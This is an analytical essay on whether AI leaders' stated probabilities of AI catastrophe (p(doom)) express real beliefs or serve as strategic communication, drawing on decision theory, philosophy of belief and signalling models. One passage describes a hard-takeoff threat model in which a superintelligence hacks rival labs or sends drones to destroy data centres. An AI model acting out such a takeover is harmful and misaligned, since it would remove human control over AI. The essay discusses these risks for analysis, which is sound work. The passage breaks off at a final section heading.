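# Do stated probabilities of AI catastrophe express beliefs that guide action, or are they public communication?

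## Stated probabilities of AI catastrophe and what they might mean

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparably severe catastrophe. People who work on AI give these figures, which are often high, in interviews, on podcasts and on social media. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has estimated a 10 to 25 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, has put his figure at around 20 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who pioneered the neural networks behind such models, puts it between 10 and 20 per cent. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists these three estimates and two more extreme views. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, says 99.99 per cent, while Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's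 chief AI scientist, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

Hinton resigned from Google in 2023, citing his age but also warning that the technology was growing more dangerous, as Harford (2026) recounts in *The problem with P(doom)*. Amodei and Musk are still building AI. So is Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In September 2026, after a colleague's resignation had put the subject on front pages, Hubinger wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was above 10 per cent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* compared this to an imagined case in which Boeing's head of safety tells passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing does not yet know how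 to make it safe.

We would not expect that person to go back to work on the aircraft the next morning. The AI builders may not mean their numbers, or they may mean them but let them make little difference to what they do. They may also have a reason to build despite a risk of this size, such as that somebody more careless would otherwise build the same thing. To choose among these explanations, it helps to know what the numbers refer to.

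### What p(doom) leaves open

L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* (2026), drawing on a New York Times article, traces the term p(doom) to a Boston programmer in 2009 and credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with making it popular. The programmer, Tim Tyler, used it in comments on LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss reasoning and AI risk. People were already arguing about the sincerity of these estimates in 2010, when Tyler criticised the Singularity Institute, a charity that raised money to prevent an AI disaster. He argued that anyone who wanted to know p(doom) should not ask an organisation that needed donations to save the world. A defender of the institute replied that its staff could earn five times as much elsewhere.

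The term became common outside such forums in 2023, and by the start of 2024 some of the people most worried about AI wanted to stop using it. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, complained that people use one label for many quantities, such as the chance that AI kills everyone within five or ten years, the chance that it does so within a century or two, and the chance that everyone dies if somebody builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

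Stated probabilities of AI catastrophe refer to different events. Hinton and Hubinger are talking about extinction, while Amodei's best-known figure covers a broader set of outcomes. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom) at a Washington conference in September 2025, he said that he hated the term, then gave a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 per cent chance that they go really, really well, as Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports. A world in which AI props up a lasting dictatorship has surely gone really badly, though everyone in it might still be alive.

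Stated probabilities of AI catastrophe can blur distinct outcomes, and which one a speaker has in mind can change the figure a great deal. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk "catastrophic" if it would harm roughly a tenth of the world's population but humanity could recover. They call it "existential" if humanity could not recover, which includes extinction, permanent disempowerment (humans survive but lose control of their future for good) and unremovable totalitarian rule. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and has since joined its board, estimated in 2023 that there was about a 50 per cent chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about a 20 per cent chance that AI would take over. In September 2026 he warned, without giving a number, of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and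 irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The warning appeared in Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Loss of control might well end in mass death, and Christiano has said that most people could die, but it is a different event from the human extinction in the headline.

A comment under King's post imagines two people who mean different things by p(doom). One puts hers at 90 per cent, meaning human disempowerment, and the other puts his at 5 per cent, meaning that AI kills everybody. Both think disempowerment very likely, but she leaves the conversation believing that he thinks it improbable, when he considers it an acceptable tradeoff.

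The period matters just as much. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent covers ten years. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gave about 5 per cent by 2070, which Carlsmith raised to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. Without their dates, Hubinger's figure and Carlsmith's later one look the same. But a 10 per cent risk spread evenly over the 48 years from 2022 to 2070 is only about 2 per cent a decade, while a risk of 10 per cent a decade would compound to 41 per cent over five decades (1 − 0.9⁵). Hardly anybody thinks the risk is spread evenly, so these calculations only illustrate how much two such estimates can differ. Amodei gave no date for his 25 per cent.

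Stated probabilities also differ in whether they assume that powerful AI gets built. The probability of catastrophe by some date is roughly the probability that somebody builds sufficiently powerful AI by then, multiplied by the probability of catastrophe if they do. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, explained his 2023 figure of around 20 per cent this way. His inputs included a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI within a decade and a better-than-even chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. Someone who quotes only the second input sounds far more alarmed than someone who quotes the result, even if they hold the same views.

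A stated probability can also depend on whether the speaker takes other people's opinions into account. Hinton said in 2024 that his own reasoning alone led him to a figure above 50 per cent. His more familiar figure of 10 to 20 per cent allows for the opinions of others who are less worried. Both are honest answers to the question of what he thinks.

Carlsmith estimated the probability that, by 2070, AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity. He broke the argument into six premises, from "it will become possible and affordable to build such systems" to "this would count as an existential catastrophe", and gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones hold. He still called the result "highly-unstable" and hoped that readers would argue with the premises more than with the total. Very few other public estimates are specified in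 this much detail. For this reason, *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart published by Simon Fraser University, advises caution in comparing them.

### Beliefs, reports and actions

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1, rather than a frequency. As the explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* points out, a person who gives a p(doom) of 20 per cent does not mean that doom has happened in 20 per cent of past cases. There are no such cases. Nor do they mean a 20 per cent chance that disaster is already inevitable, although a comment on the LessWrong post *taboo p doom* notes that the word "doom" can be misread that way.

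Having a credence, reporting it and acting on it are separate things. Suppose a homeowner thinks the chance of a flood in any given year is 1 per cent, which is her credence. If she tells a neighbour "1 per cent", she makes a sincere report, because she states the number she believes to be her credence. If she tells the local council "5 per cent" because she wants a flood wall, she makes a strategic report, which is a number chosen wholly or partly for its effect on the hearer. She would also be making a strategic report if she told a buyer "one in a thousand" to help sell the house.

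A person's credence guides her actions if she uses it in choosing what to do, so that a large enough change in it would change her choices. Suppose a flood would cost her £300,000 and insurance costs £1,000 a year. If she thinks the annual chance of a flood is 1 per cent, her expected loss is £3,000 a year, and she buys the policy. At 0.1 per cent it would be £300, and she would not. Moving from 1 to 2 per cent changes nothing, because she buys the policy either way. An observer who sees just the policy, and assumes she weighs expected cost alone, can therefore infer only that her credence is above a third of one per cent.

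Carlsmith remarks that anyone who cares about the future and tries to influence it will often express "bets" about it through action, even without explicit forecasts. Conduct is therefore evidence of belief, but it is coarse evidence. A researcher who would behave identically at 10 and at 25 per cent can have a credence that guides action while being quite casual about the exact number. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates the probability of AI catastrophe is "really just making a wild guess". Such a guess can still be sincere, and the belief that guides his conduct may be only that the probability is too high to ignore.

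### Three readings of the numbers

On one reading, the stated probability expresses a belief that guides decisions. Amodei, for example, would really have a credence of about 25 per cent, and he would run Anthropic differently if it fell to 1 per cent or rose to 90. He could hold this belief and still keep building, but he would have to weigh the risk in his decisions, and it would sometimes have to change what he spends on safety, when he delays a model, or whether he stays in the business.

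Another possibility is that people sincerely hold the belief but it has little effect on what they do, just as people who know the risks of smoking still smoke. Musk's remark in July 2025, soon after the release of Grok 4, may be an example. He thought AI would most likely be good, but had somewhat reconciled himself to the alternative, since "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." Taken literally, he believes a bad outcome is possible and has decided not to let that change his plans. The remark may also have been bravado, and it isn't enough evidence to decide between the two readings.

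A speaker may instead choose the number for its effect on listeners. Many people read Hubinger's post this way. Axios describes two common reactions to the post, which came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Some called it a disastrous communications slip, and others called it calculated fear marketing. These reactions contradict each other, because a slip of this kind is a sincere statement that hurts the company, while marketing is meant to help it. Hubinger insisted that he was sincere ("we really do earnestly believe"), but a sincere person and a good marketer would both write that.

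People may also state probabilities for social rather than financial reasons. King thinks that many people concerned about AI have come to use a high p(doom) to show that they belong to the group, or just to start a conversation, and that this corrupts discussion of the real probability. He calls his post "complete speculation", informed by a lot of arguing on Twitter, so it is only testimony from inside the community. The economics writer Harford makes a related point about forecasts in general, which people also offer as small talk, to attract attention or to build a reputation.

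If people state probabilities strategically, they may understate their beliefs as easily as overstate them. An executive who believes the probability is 40 per cent might say 10 to avoid looking like a crank or frightening customers and regulators, or might avoid giving a number. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, said in 2025 that he was "optimistic on the p(doom) scenarios" but conceded that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high", which could mean almost any figure. This doesn't prove that he was hiding a number, but it does mean that suspicion cannot fall only on people who state large ones. The Simon Fraser University chart marks everyone who builds or funds the systems in question, whatever their estimate, and describes the mark as a note about professional constraints, not an accusation of dishonesty.

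Both readings can also apply to the same person. A founder might believe the probability is 15 per cent, tell a journalist 25 and a pension fund 5, let her belief guide how many safety researchers she hires, and ignore it when deciding whether to train the next model. It is more useful to ask which decisions her belief affects, and how her statements change with the audience, than whether she "really believes it".

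### Why the answer matters

Regulators, investors and the public have little direct means of judging how dangerous future AI will be, so they treat insiders' estimates as evidence about the risk. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says the median view among surveyed AI researchers is "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The institute warns against building superintelligence with present methods. Sceptics in the same debate reply that talk of doomsday distracts from present harms and could produce rules that favour the largest companies over smaller competitors. Axios reports that people outside the laboratories increasingly interpret such figures as a safety warning, and that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence.

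Numbers also lose details as people repeat them. The survey that Scher paraphrased asked about disempowerment as well as extinction. L'Express attributes the estimate of 10 per cent within ten years to Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned, whereas Harford quotes it from Hubinger's post. The source matters somewhat because Coxon had just resigned, while Hubinger has stayed.

How much a stated probability should change a listener's own estimate depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the speaker would state that number if the danger were serious, divided by the probability that they would state it if the danger were not. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is serious, which is odds of 1 to 9. If insiders are three times as likely to sound the alarm when the danger is serious as when it is not, the odds become 3 to 9, and the senator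 should move to 25 per cent. If insiders would sound the alarm either way, because it brings them attention and recruits, the ratio is 1 and the senator should stay at 10 per cent. Likewise, a company's claim that its product is safe gives the senator no evidence if the company would make that claim in any case.

Whether a stated probability is sincere is a separate question from whether it is accurate. Yampolskiy and LeCun may both mean exactly what they say, and at least one of them is badly wrong. A company that inflated its estimate to impress investors could still be right, by luck or because the risk was higher than its own staff believed. Proof that Hinton believes his estimate of 10 to 20 per cent would not show that the estimate is accurate. He told the BBC that 10 per cent was "not unreasonable", and that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

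## When a high stated risk is consistent with building the technology

In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, Goedecke, a software engineer who has followed the AI safety community for years, rejects the argument that anyone who really believed in the risk would be bombing data centres instead of posting on Twitter. Some people made this argument after the resignation at Anthropic in September 2026. Many people reason similarly when an AI developer gives a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. They conclude that the developer cannot mean it, because nobody who believed that would keep building AI.

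A high stated risk can seem inconsistent with building AI because people in other fields stop at far lower risks. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, according to *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt to the development of superintelligence. A government would immediately shut a bridge that had a 10 per cent chance of killing even one person. Shutting the bridge would remove all of the danger from it, whereas an AI company that shuts down removes only the part of the danger that depends on that company. The size of that part depends on what everybody else would do.

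### The decision rule

Suppose a developer has to choose between building powerful AI and abstaining. B is the benefit she expects from building, compared with abstaining, and it covers everything she cares about except the catastrophe itself, such as money or cures for diseases. L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, in the same units as B. The expected value of building is B minus L times the probability of catastrophe if she builds. The expected value of abstaining is just minus L times the probability of catastrophe if she abstains. Building comes out ahead when

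B > (p if I build − p if I abstain) × L

The difference in brackets is the counterfactual risk, which is the amount by which her own decision changes the probability of catastrophe.

Suppose two developers, Marta and Colin, each tell a journalist that the risk of AI catastrophe is 20 per cent. Both are building, so 20 per cent is also the risk each sees if they build. Marta thinks the risk would be 22 per cent if she abstained, because less careful rivals would build the same systems. Her counterfactual risk is minus 2 percentage points, so she should build for any positive B, and even for a negative B above −0.02 L. Colin thinks his company is far ahead and the others would slow down without it, so his abstaining would cut the risk to 5 per cent. He should build only if B exceeds 0.15 L.

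That is a very high bar. If L is the death of 8 billion people, 0.15 L is 1.2 billion deaths. About 60 million people die each year, so Colin's AI would have to do as much good as preventing every death in the world for twenty years. Some enthusiasts hope for benefits on that scale. If Colin also counts the people who would otherwise have lived in future centuries, hardly any benefit to people alive today would be enough.

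The rule depends on the difference between each person's two figures, not on the total risk that Marta and Colin state to the journalist. Marta would make the same choice if her figures were 50 and 52 per cent, or 1 and 3. Colin's bar would stay at 0.15 L if his were 90 and 75. A listener who knows only that someone puts the risk at 20 per cent and is building the technology therefore learns little about whether they believe that figure.

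Continuing to build is only weak evidence that a speaker is insincere. If 90 per cent of insincere speakers would go on building, and 70 per cent of sincere ones would too, mostly because they think as Marta does, the likelihood ratio is 9 to 7. A listener who began at even odds would then be only 56 per cent confident that the speaker was insincere. I made up these numbers, but the result changes much only if sincere people who think like Marta are rare. They are probably common inside AI companies, because people who think like Colin have a strong reason to leave or never to join. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *If Anyone Builds It* that the people who genuinely understood the threat did not start AI companies. Such selection could fill an industry with people who sincerely state high risks and believe that their own contribution to them is small.

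The remark about bombing data centres fails for a similar reason. As Goedecke points out, nobody can bomb every data centre in the world. Attacking one would be murderous, and other companies would still build the same thing, so even someone with no moral objection to violence would have little reason to think it lowered the risk.

### Whose gain and whose loss

The rule does not settle what a developer should count in B and L. If she counts only what happens to herself, she can believe the risk is large and still expect to gain by adding to it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an engineer at OpenAI who thinks that everyone will probably die but that his own work barely affects the probability, and who earns a six- or seven-figure salary. Suppose his work raises the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, and he values his own survival at $10 million. His private expected loss is $1,000,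 which he would earn back within a week. The expected loss to everybody is 800,000 lives. He can be sincere about the 20 per cent, and even use it in his calculations, while nearly all of the expected harm falls on other people. Yudkowsky and Soares think this explanation contains some truth but that cynics make too much of it.

Developers may also disagree about how bad the catastrophe would be. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed us all, since humans need not be the final form of intelligent life. Someone who sees AI as a worthy successor puts a lower value on L, and could sincerely state a risk of 20 or even 80 per cent and still build the technology. Very few developers say anything like this in public.

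The rule weighs each outcome by its probability, but some people have more appetite for risk and will accept a chance of a terrible outcome if the upside is good enough. Amodei has restated his own estimate to stress the 75 to 90 per cent chance that "everything goes fine". Yudkowsky and Soares call this scope neglect, which means failing to give a bigger harm a proportionately bigger weight. It could also be the considered view of someone who thinks an excellent future is worth a large gamble. Other people can fairly object that he is gambling with their lives, but that is an objection to his ethics, and he may still be stating his estimate honestly.

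People also get used to danger. By the 1950s anaesthetists were losing between 1 and 10 patients in every 10,000, and the rate stayed there for more than two decades. They knew the rate, but it seemed low next to the complications of surgery. In the 1980s they adopted a simple set of monitoring standards and cut deaths by a factor of about a hundred. Researchers who casually discuss p(doom) figures may have grown used to a 20 per cent risk in a similar way.

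### "Someone will build it anyway, better us"

Builders usually defend themselves by arguing that others would build the technology anyway. Musk has offered a weak version of this argument. He said in June 2025 that he had dragged his feet on AI and humanoid robots because he did not want to "make Terminator real", but realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not" and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. In terms of the decision rule, he thinks the probability of catastrophe is the same whether he builds or abstains. Any benefit is then enough to justify building, including the interest of taking part, and he need not claim that xAI is more careful than its rivals.

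The strong version, "better us than them", does include that claim. A developer who holds this view is in Marta's position, because she thinks the risk would be higher if she stayed out. Goedecke explains why some researchers think the difference in risk could be enormous. They expect a "hard takeoff", in which the first AI that is good at improving itself gets better at it with each round and soon leaves every competitor behind. The company that owns it could then stop everyone else. Some researchers expect a superintelligence to do this straight away, by hacking rival laboratories, persuading them to give up, or sending drones to destroy their data centres. If that is right, someone who thinks she can build an aligned AI may be obliged to try to build it first.

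This is a good answer to the charge of insincerity, because the more dangerous Marta thinks the technology is, the more she cares who builds it, and the more reason she has to build it now. But this answer relies on the hard takeoff. If progress is gradual, several companies will reach similar capabilities within months of each other, and it matters much less who is first. A new entrant may then mainly give the others another reason to hurry. Marta has to include this effect in her estimates, which could move her a long way towards Colin's position.

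Critics reply that the argument is convenient, since it supports what an ambitious founder would want to do anyway. They also say it is hard to falsify. Nobody will ever observe a world in which xAI or Anthropic did not exist, so no event can prove that Marta's 22 per cent should have been 15. This leaves a lot of room for motivated reasoning, the habit of going easy on arguments for conclusions we already like. Colin can reach Marta's conclusion by raising a single private guess from 5 to 22 per cent, without changing the 20 per cent he gives to journalists. He can therefore be honest about his public estimate while deceiving himself about the private one that decides what he does.

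AI researchers now often say that they have to build superintelligence because China would otherwise do it first. In If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares write that this was not the reason people gave when OpenAI began. They guess that the argument appeals because it sounds like it could justify the work, whether or not it is anybody's real motive. The timing suggests that the founders did not start because of China. It is weaker evidence about why they continue, since people often find new reasons for staying in a job.

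If three rival companies each believe that the world is safest when they win, at least two of them are wrong. Weaker claims can be true together. For example, two companies can both be right that they are more careful than a third.

### Checking the argument against conduct

Nobody can observe the world in which Marta abstains, but outsiders can check other consequences of her argument. She says she builds because her rivals would build anyway. An agreement that bound all of them, including her, would remove that reason. Suppose a verified worldwide halt would cut the risk by 18 percentage points, to 2 per cent, whereas stopping alone would raise it by 2 points. She should then favour the halt, unless she thinks the world would lose benefits worth more than 0.18 L or that nobody could enforce it. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point against people who cite China as a reason to build. They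 argue that someone who thought a Chinese superintelligence and an American one were both likely to be horrible would at least raise the possibility of a treaty, and they do not think China's public position in mid-2025 gave any reason not to.

Marta should also share her safety methods with competitors, because a safer rival lowers the risk whoever wins. She should be willing to stand aside for a more careful company. OpenAI made a similar promise in its 2018 charter, saying it would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to human-level AI first and would help it instead. And she should be able to say what evidence would persuade her that her company was no longer the safer one.

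If a company says it is trapped in a race but opposes every measure that would slow all the competitors, it is hard to believe that the race is its reason for building. It might still have honest objections to a particular bill, for example that the bill would bind only law-abiding countries. Support for a binding rule is weaker evidence that the company means what it says, because a large company can also gain from rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Support is most informative when the rule would take away the company's own lead.

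### Does a credence have to show itself in action?

So far I have assumed that developers have a definite credence and consult it when they choose. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, argued in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability" that a degree of belief is a disposition to act, roughly measurable by the bets a person would take. Somebody with a credence of 20 per cent in rain would pay up to 20p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. If Ramsey was right, an AI developer has a credence of 20 per cent only if he is disposed to act accordingly, and saying the number in an interview is weak evidence that he is. Building the technology would not disprove the credence, because his choice also depends on B and L. A direct bet on human extinction could not measure it either, since nobody would be alive to collect.

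Ramsey later changed part of this view in *Probability and Partial Belief*, a note written in 1929. He stopped reading probability as a description of psychology and treated it as a condition of consistency on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility. We would then ask whether the developer's 20 per cent estimate fits with his other probabilities, his values and his choices. Suppose the developer, Colin, expects only modest benefits from AI, cares about everybody's life equally, and builds anyway. To be consistent, he has to change his estimate or at least one of these, but we cannot infer from the inconsistency alone that the estimate is false.

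In *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek doubt that betting can define credence. A person may refuse a bet because she disapproves of gambling. They also imagine a monk who has opinions about what is likely but no preferences, and so no reason to accept or refuse any bet. They conclude that we should treat degree of belief as a basic notion that helps to explain behaviour but is not defined by it. On this view, a developer could really have a 20 per cent credence in catastrophe even if none of his choices showed it. Building the technology would therefore not refute his stated number, but his sincerity would be harder to establish.

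Eriksson and Rabinowicz point out, in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, that a person's credence in an event can differ from her credence that it would happen if she bet on it. I may be fairly sure that I will sleep well tonight, but not if I have staked my house on it. Building AI can likewise change the risk of catastrophe. A researcher who is still deciding whether to join a company may think the overall risk is 20 per cent and the risk with her help 19. If we ask for her p(doom) and then try to infer it from her decision to join, we confuse these two numbers.

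### Sincere words and divided conduct

We tend to assume that a belief this alarming would affect what people do. *Understanding Belief Behavior Correspondence Beliefs and Belief to Behavior Inferences* (2025), a psychology paper, argues that journalists and other lay observers often treat beliefs as the main drivers of behaviour, while psychologists' own theories have failed to explain when a particular belief influences what someone does. The most familiar reasons people don't act on their beliefs are weakness of will and self-deception. A developer may judge that he ought to resign but put it off until after the next model. Or he may deceive himself, as Thomas Midgley did when he insisted that the lead he worked with was safe and gave himself lead poisoning. But a developer who puts the risk at 20 per cent isn't denying the danger as Midgley did, so if he is deceiving himself, it is probably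 about something else, such as his ability to control what he builds.

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel thinks that many people who act against what they profess neither quite believe it nor quite fail to believe it. One of his examples is Kaipeng, whom the Stoics have convinced that death is not bad. Kaipeng argues for this sincerely but trembles on the battlefield. Another is Ben, who reads that the bridge on his way to work is closed and understands this, but drives towards it the next two mornings. Schwitzgebel holds that a belief is a cluster of dispositions. He borrows an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom believing that the ice is dangerously thin includes saying so and warning other skaters, and also skating warily and shuddering at the thought of falling through.

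An AI developer who states a 20 per cent risk and warns the public, but is no more wary than the head of any other software company, has only some of these dispositions. Schwitzgebel would call him an in-between case. He also thinks such cases are one reason a single number often describes a person's confidence poorly. The 20 per cent figure might describe very well how the developer argues in a debate without being any guide to how he plans next year's budget.

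Schwitzgebel allows for excuses. A skater who fails to warn others because the sun is in his eyes may still believe that the ice is thin. "Better us than them" is a similar excuse, and it can explain why a developer who states a high risk builds the technology anyway. But Schwitzgebel insists that there must be limits, because with enough excuses we could credit anybody with any belief. "Better us than them" does not explain building the technology carelessly. If the developer needs a separate excuse for each rushed release and each neglected precaution, there is less and less reason to say that he believes in the danger.

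Other philosophers, such as Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler, hold that we believe what we endorse when we reflect on the evidence. On their view, the developer does believe the risk is 20 per cent, and his calm at work is only a habitual, automatic response, which Gendler calls an "alief". David Hunter gives more weight to conduct, so he would be more inclined to say that the developer does not believe it. Rowbottom, in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, argues that a person's degree of belief may change sharply with context. The developer's credence could be 20 per cent in a podcast studio and 2 per cent in a product meeting, and he would be sincere in both places. Schwitzgebel objects that this leaves us unable to describe someone's overall attitude when they are, say, mowing the lawn. In a later essay, *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, he argues that we should judge belief by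 people's overall ways of acting and reacting, because these are what we ought to care about most. A regulator has good reason to agree with him, since she needs to know which number the company uses when it decides what to train.

Van Leeuwen (2014) argues in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief* that "belief" covers two different attitudes. People rely on factual beliefs, such as that the tap gives water, in every setting, draw further conclusions from them, and tend to drop them when the evidence goes the other way. Religious credences, as he calls the other attitude, mostly guide people in special settings. People feel that they ought to hold them, elaborate on them freely, and revise them on the word of special authorities. For example, anthropologists found that the Vezo of Madagascar treat ancestors as powerful when building tombs or interpreting dreams, but treat death as total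 annihilation at other times.

Van Leeuwen's distinction, which he drew for religion, could also apply to p(doom). A developer might hold his 20 per cent as a mark of seriousness, embellish it with scenarios, and change it when a respected figure in the community does, while it has no effect on his work. If it were a factual belief, it would affect what he does in planning meetings and change with experimental results. Saving for a pension would not be inconsistent with the figure, because he thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that he will need it. Levy replies in *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs* that the influence of ordinary factual beliefs also varies with context, while supernatural beliefs often guide people across many contexts. If he is right, a developer who forgets about the 20 per cent at work may hold it in the same way that people hold many ordinary beliefs.

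Yudkowsky described a related state, "belief in belief", long before there were any large AI companies. *Belief in Belief* retells a parable about a man who claims to have a dragon in his garage. When visitors ask to see it, he says it is invisible, and when they suggest throwing flour in the air to reveal its outline, he has an excuse for that too. He always knows in advance which test results he will have to explain away, so some part of him must expect an ordinary garage. He may still think it virtuous to believe in the dragon, and sincerely believe that he does.

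In *If Anyone Builds It*, he and Soares suggest that some AI executives are in a similar position, finding the arguments for danger persuasive in the abstract but not picturing their friends' children dead, and talking about the end of the world without grief or horror. Such calm is weak evidence about whether any particular executive means what they say, because Yudkowsky himself wrote in 2006 that people in general will discuss human extinction "with perfect calm".

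The developer's expectations are a better guide to what he believes than his mood. If he believes in a 20 per cent risk, he should expect some safety tests to go badly and should have decided beforehand how he will respond. If he already has a reason why no result could be alarming enough to matter, he is more like the man with the garage. One calm prediction would prove nothing, since he expects things to turn out well four times out of five, but we could learn a good deal from how he responds to many tests over several years.

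## What a speaker could gain by overstating or understating the risk

An AI developer may give a journalist a probability of catastrophe that differs from the one he believes. The journalist cannot check the figure against his private belief, and no event in the next few months is likely to prove it wrong. Economists call such a statement cheap talk, because making it has no direct consequences for the speaker and the hearer cannot verify it. Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker wants the hearer to know the truth. If a friend rings to say which café she is waiting in, you believe her, because she wants you to find it. A shopkeeper's remark that a coat suits you is less informative, because he wants to sell the coat whether or not it does.

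### How much cheap talk can tell us

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a listener can learn from a speaker whose interests differ from the listener's. In their model, the speaker knows something the listener does not and sends a message, and the listener then takes an action that affects them both.

Suppose Ruth, the chief scientist of an AI company, knows how dangerous her technology is on a scale from 0 to 100. A regulator, who thinks every value is equally likely, has to choose how strict the rules should be on the same scale. He wants the strictness to match the danger. Ruth wants the rules to be 10 points stricter, perhaps because strict rules would hold back her rivals, and he knows she wants this.

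Suppose a speaker wants the rules set 10 points above the danger, while the regulator wants them to match it. If he took her figures at face value, she would say 40 when the danger was 30. He would expect this and subtract 10, so she would say 50, and so on. He therefore can't rely on an exact figure from her, but he can rely on a cruder message. If she says only whether the danger is below or above 30, he sets the rules at the middle of the range she names, which is 15 for "below" and 65 for "above". When the danger is exactly 30, she wants the rules at 40, which is 25 points from both, so she doesn't mind which he chooses. If the danger is lower she prefers 15, and if it is higher she prefers 65. She therefore has no reason to lie, and he can believe her.

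If Ruth wanted the rules to be only 5 points stricter, she could credibly use three bands, with boundaries at about 13 and 47. If she wanted them to be 25 or more points stricter, she could not credibly tell him anything. Sobel and Crawford proved that a credible message in their model reveals only which band the truth falls in. The hearer does better the closer his interests are to the speaker's.

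The regulator also learns more from the band "below 30" than from "above 30", because Ruth would rather he thought the danger was high. If she wanted laxer rules, he would learn more when she said the danger was high. So a warning should count for more when it comes from somebody who would prefer to reassure us. Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent" is a band too, although people also speak in bands when they are simply unsure.

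### Speaking to several audiences at once

The regulator knew which way Ruth leaned. It is harder to know which way an AI founder leans, because he speaks to investors, customers, recruits and officials, who don't all want to hear the same thing. Farrell and Gibbons (1989) studied this problem in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, where a speaker addresses two hearers, separately or together.

Suppose Owen, a founder, always wants investors to think the danger is slight, and always wants the safety researchers he hopes to hire to think it is serious. Neither group should believe what he tells it in private. But suppose that when the danger is serious, saying so gains him 3 units with the researchers and loses him 1 with the investors, and when it is slight, saying so gains him 3 with the investors and loses him 1 with the researchers. If he has to make one public statement to both groups, he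 does best by telling the truth in either case. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

The second audience can also make the speaker less honest. Owen might tell a regulator in private that the danger was serious because he wanted the government's help. If saying so in public would lose him more with investors than he gained from the regulator, he would keep quiet. Farrell and Gibbons compare this to a letter of recommendation, whose writer may be less honest if the person it describes is going to read it. So we cannot assume that speakers are always more honest about the risk in private than in public, or the reverse.

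Their model also always allows an outcome in which hearers ignore the speaker, who therefore has no reason to be informative. A public that had decided all AI warnings were marketing would learn nothing from them, even if a company was telling the truth.

People also use several channels, and lying is penalised more heavily in some than in others. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) extends Sobel and Crawford's model to this case. An AI company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States has to file a registration statement called an S-1, and it is legally liable for material misstatements and omissions. An executive can say "25 per cent" on a podcast without penalty, while a false account of the risks in the S-1 could lead to a lawsuit, so the S-1 is better evidence of what the company believes. But lawyers also list remote risks to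 protect the company, so the inclusion of a risk is weak evidence that the company thinks it likely.

In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik contrasts cheap talk with models in which a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. Safety test results are closer to the second kind of model, at least if outsiders can repeat the test. If a company could easily publish its results and doesn't, people have some reason to suspect that they are bad. That inference is much weaker when an executive declines to give a p(doom), because he could not prove that the number he gave was his real estimate.

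### Signals that cost something

Speakers can make themselves more credible by making a sacrifice. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how. Suppose some workers are worth 2 to an employer and others are worth 1, and employers cannot tell them apart. Education teaches them nothing useful, but the less able find it harder, so each unit costs them 1 and costs able workers 0.5. If employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else, able workers get the education and are left with 1.25, which is more than the 1 they would earn without it. Less able workers would be left with only 0.5, so they don't get the education. Employers can then identify the able workers by their education.

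The signal works because its cost differs between the two kinds of worker, so a large cost is not enough on its own. If an AI company spends $100 million on safety research, and the reputation this brings is worth $200 million in sales, a company that cared nothing for safety would spend the money too. The spending is better evidence that a company believes in the danger if it would be a bad investment for one that did not. Likewise, a researcher who resigns and gives up valuable shares sends a credible signal only if someone indifferent to the risk would not have given up the shares for the publicity or the next job.

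### Forecasters who shade their numbers

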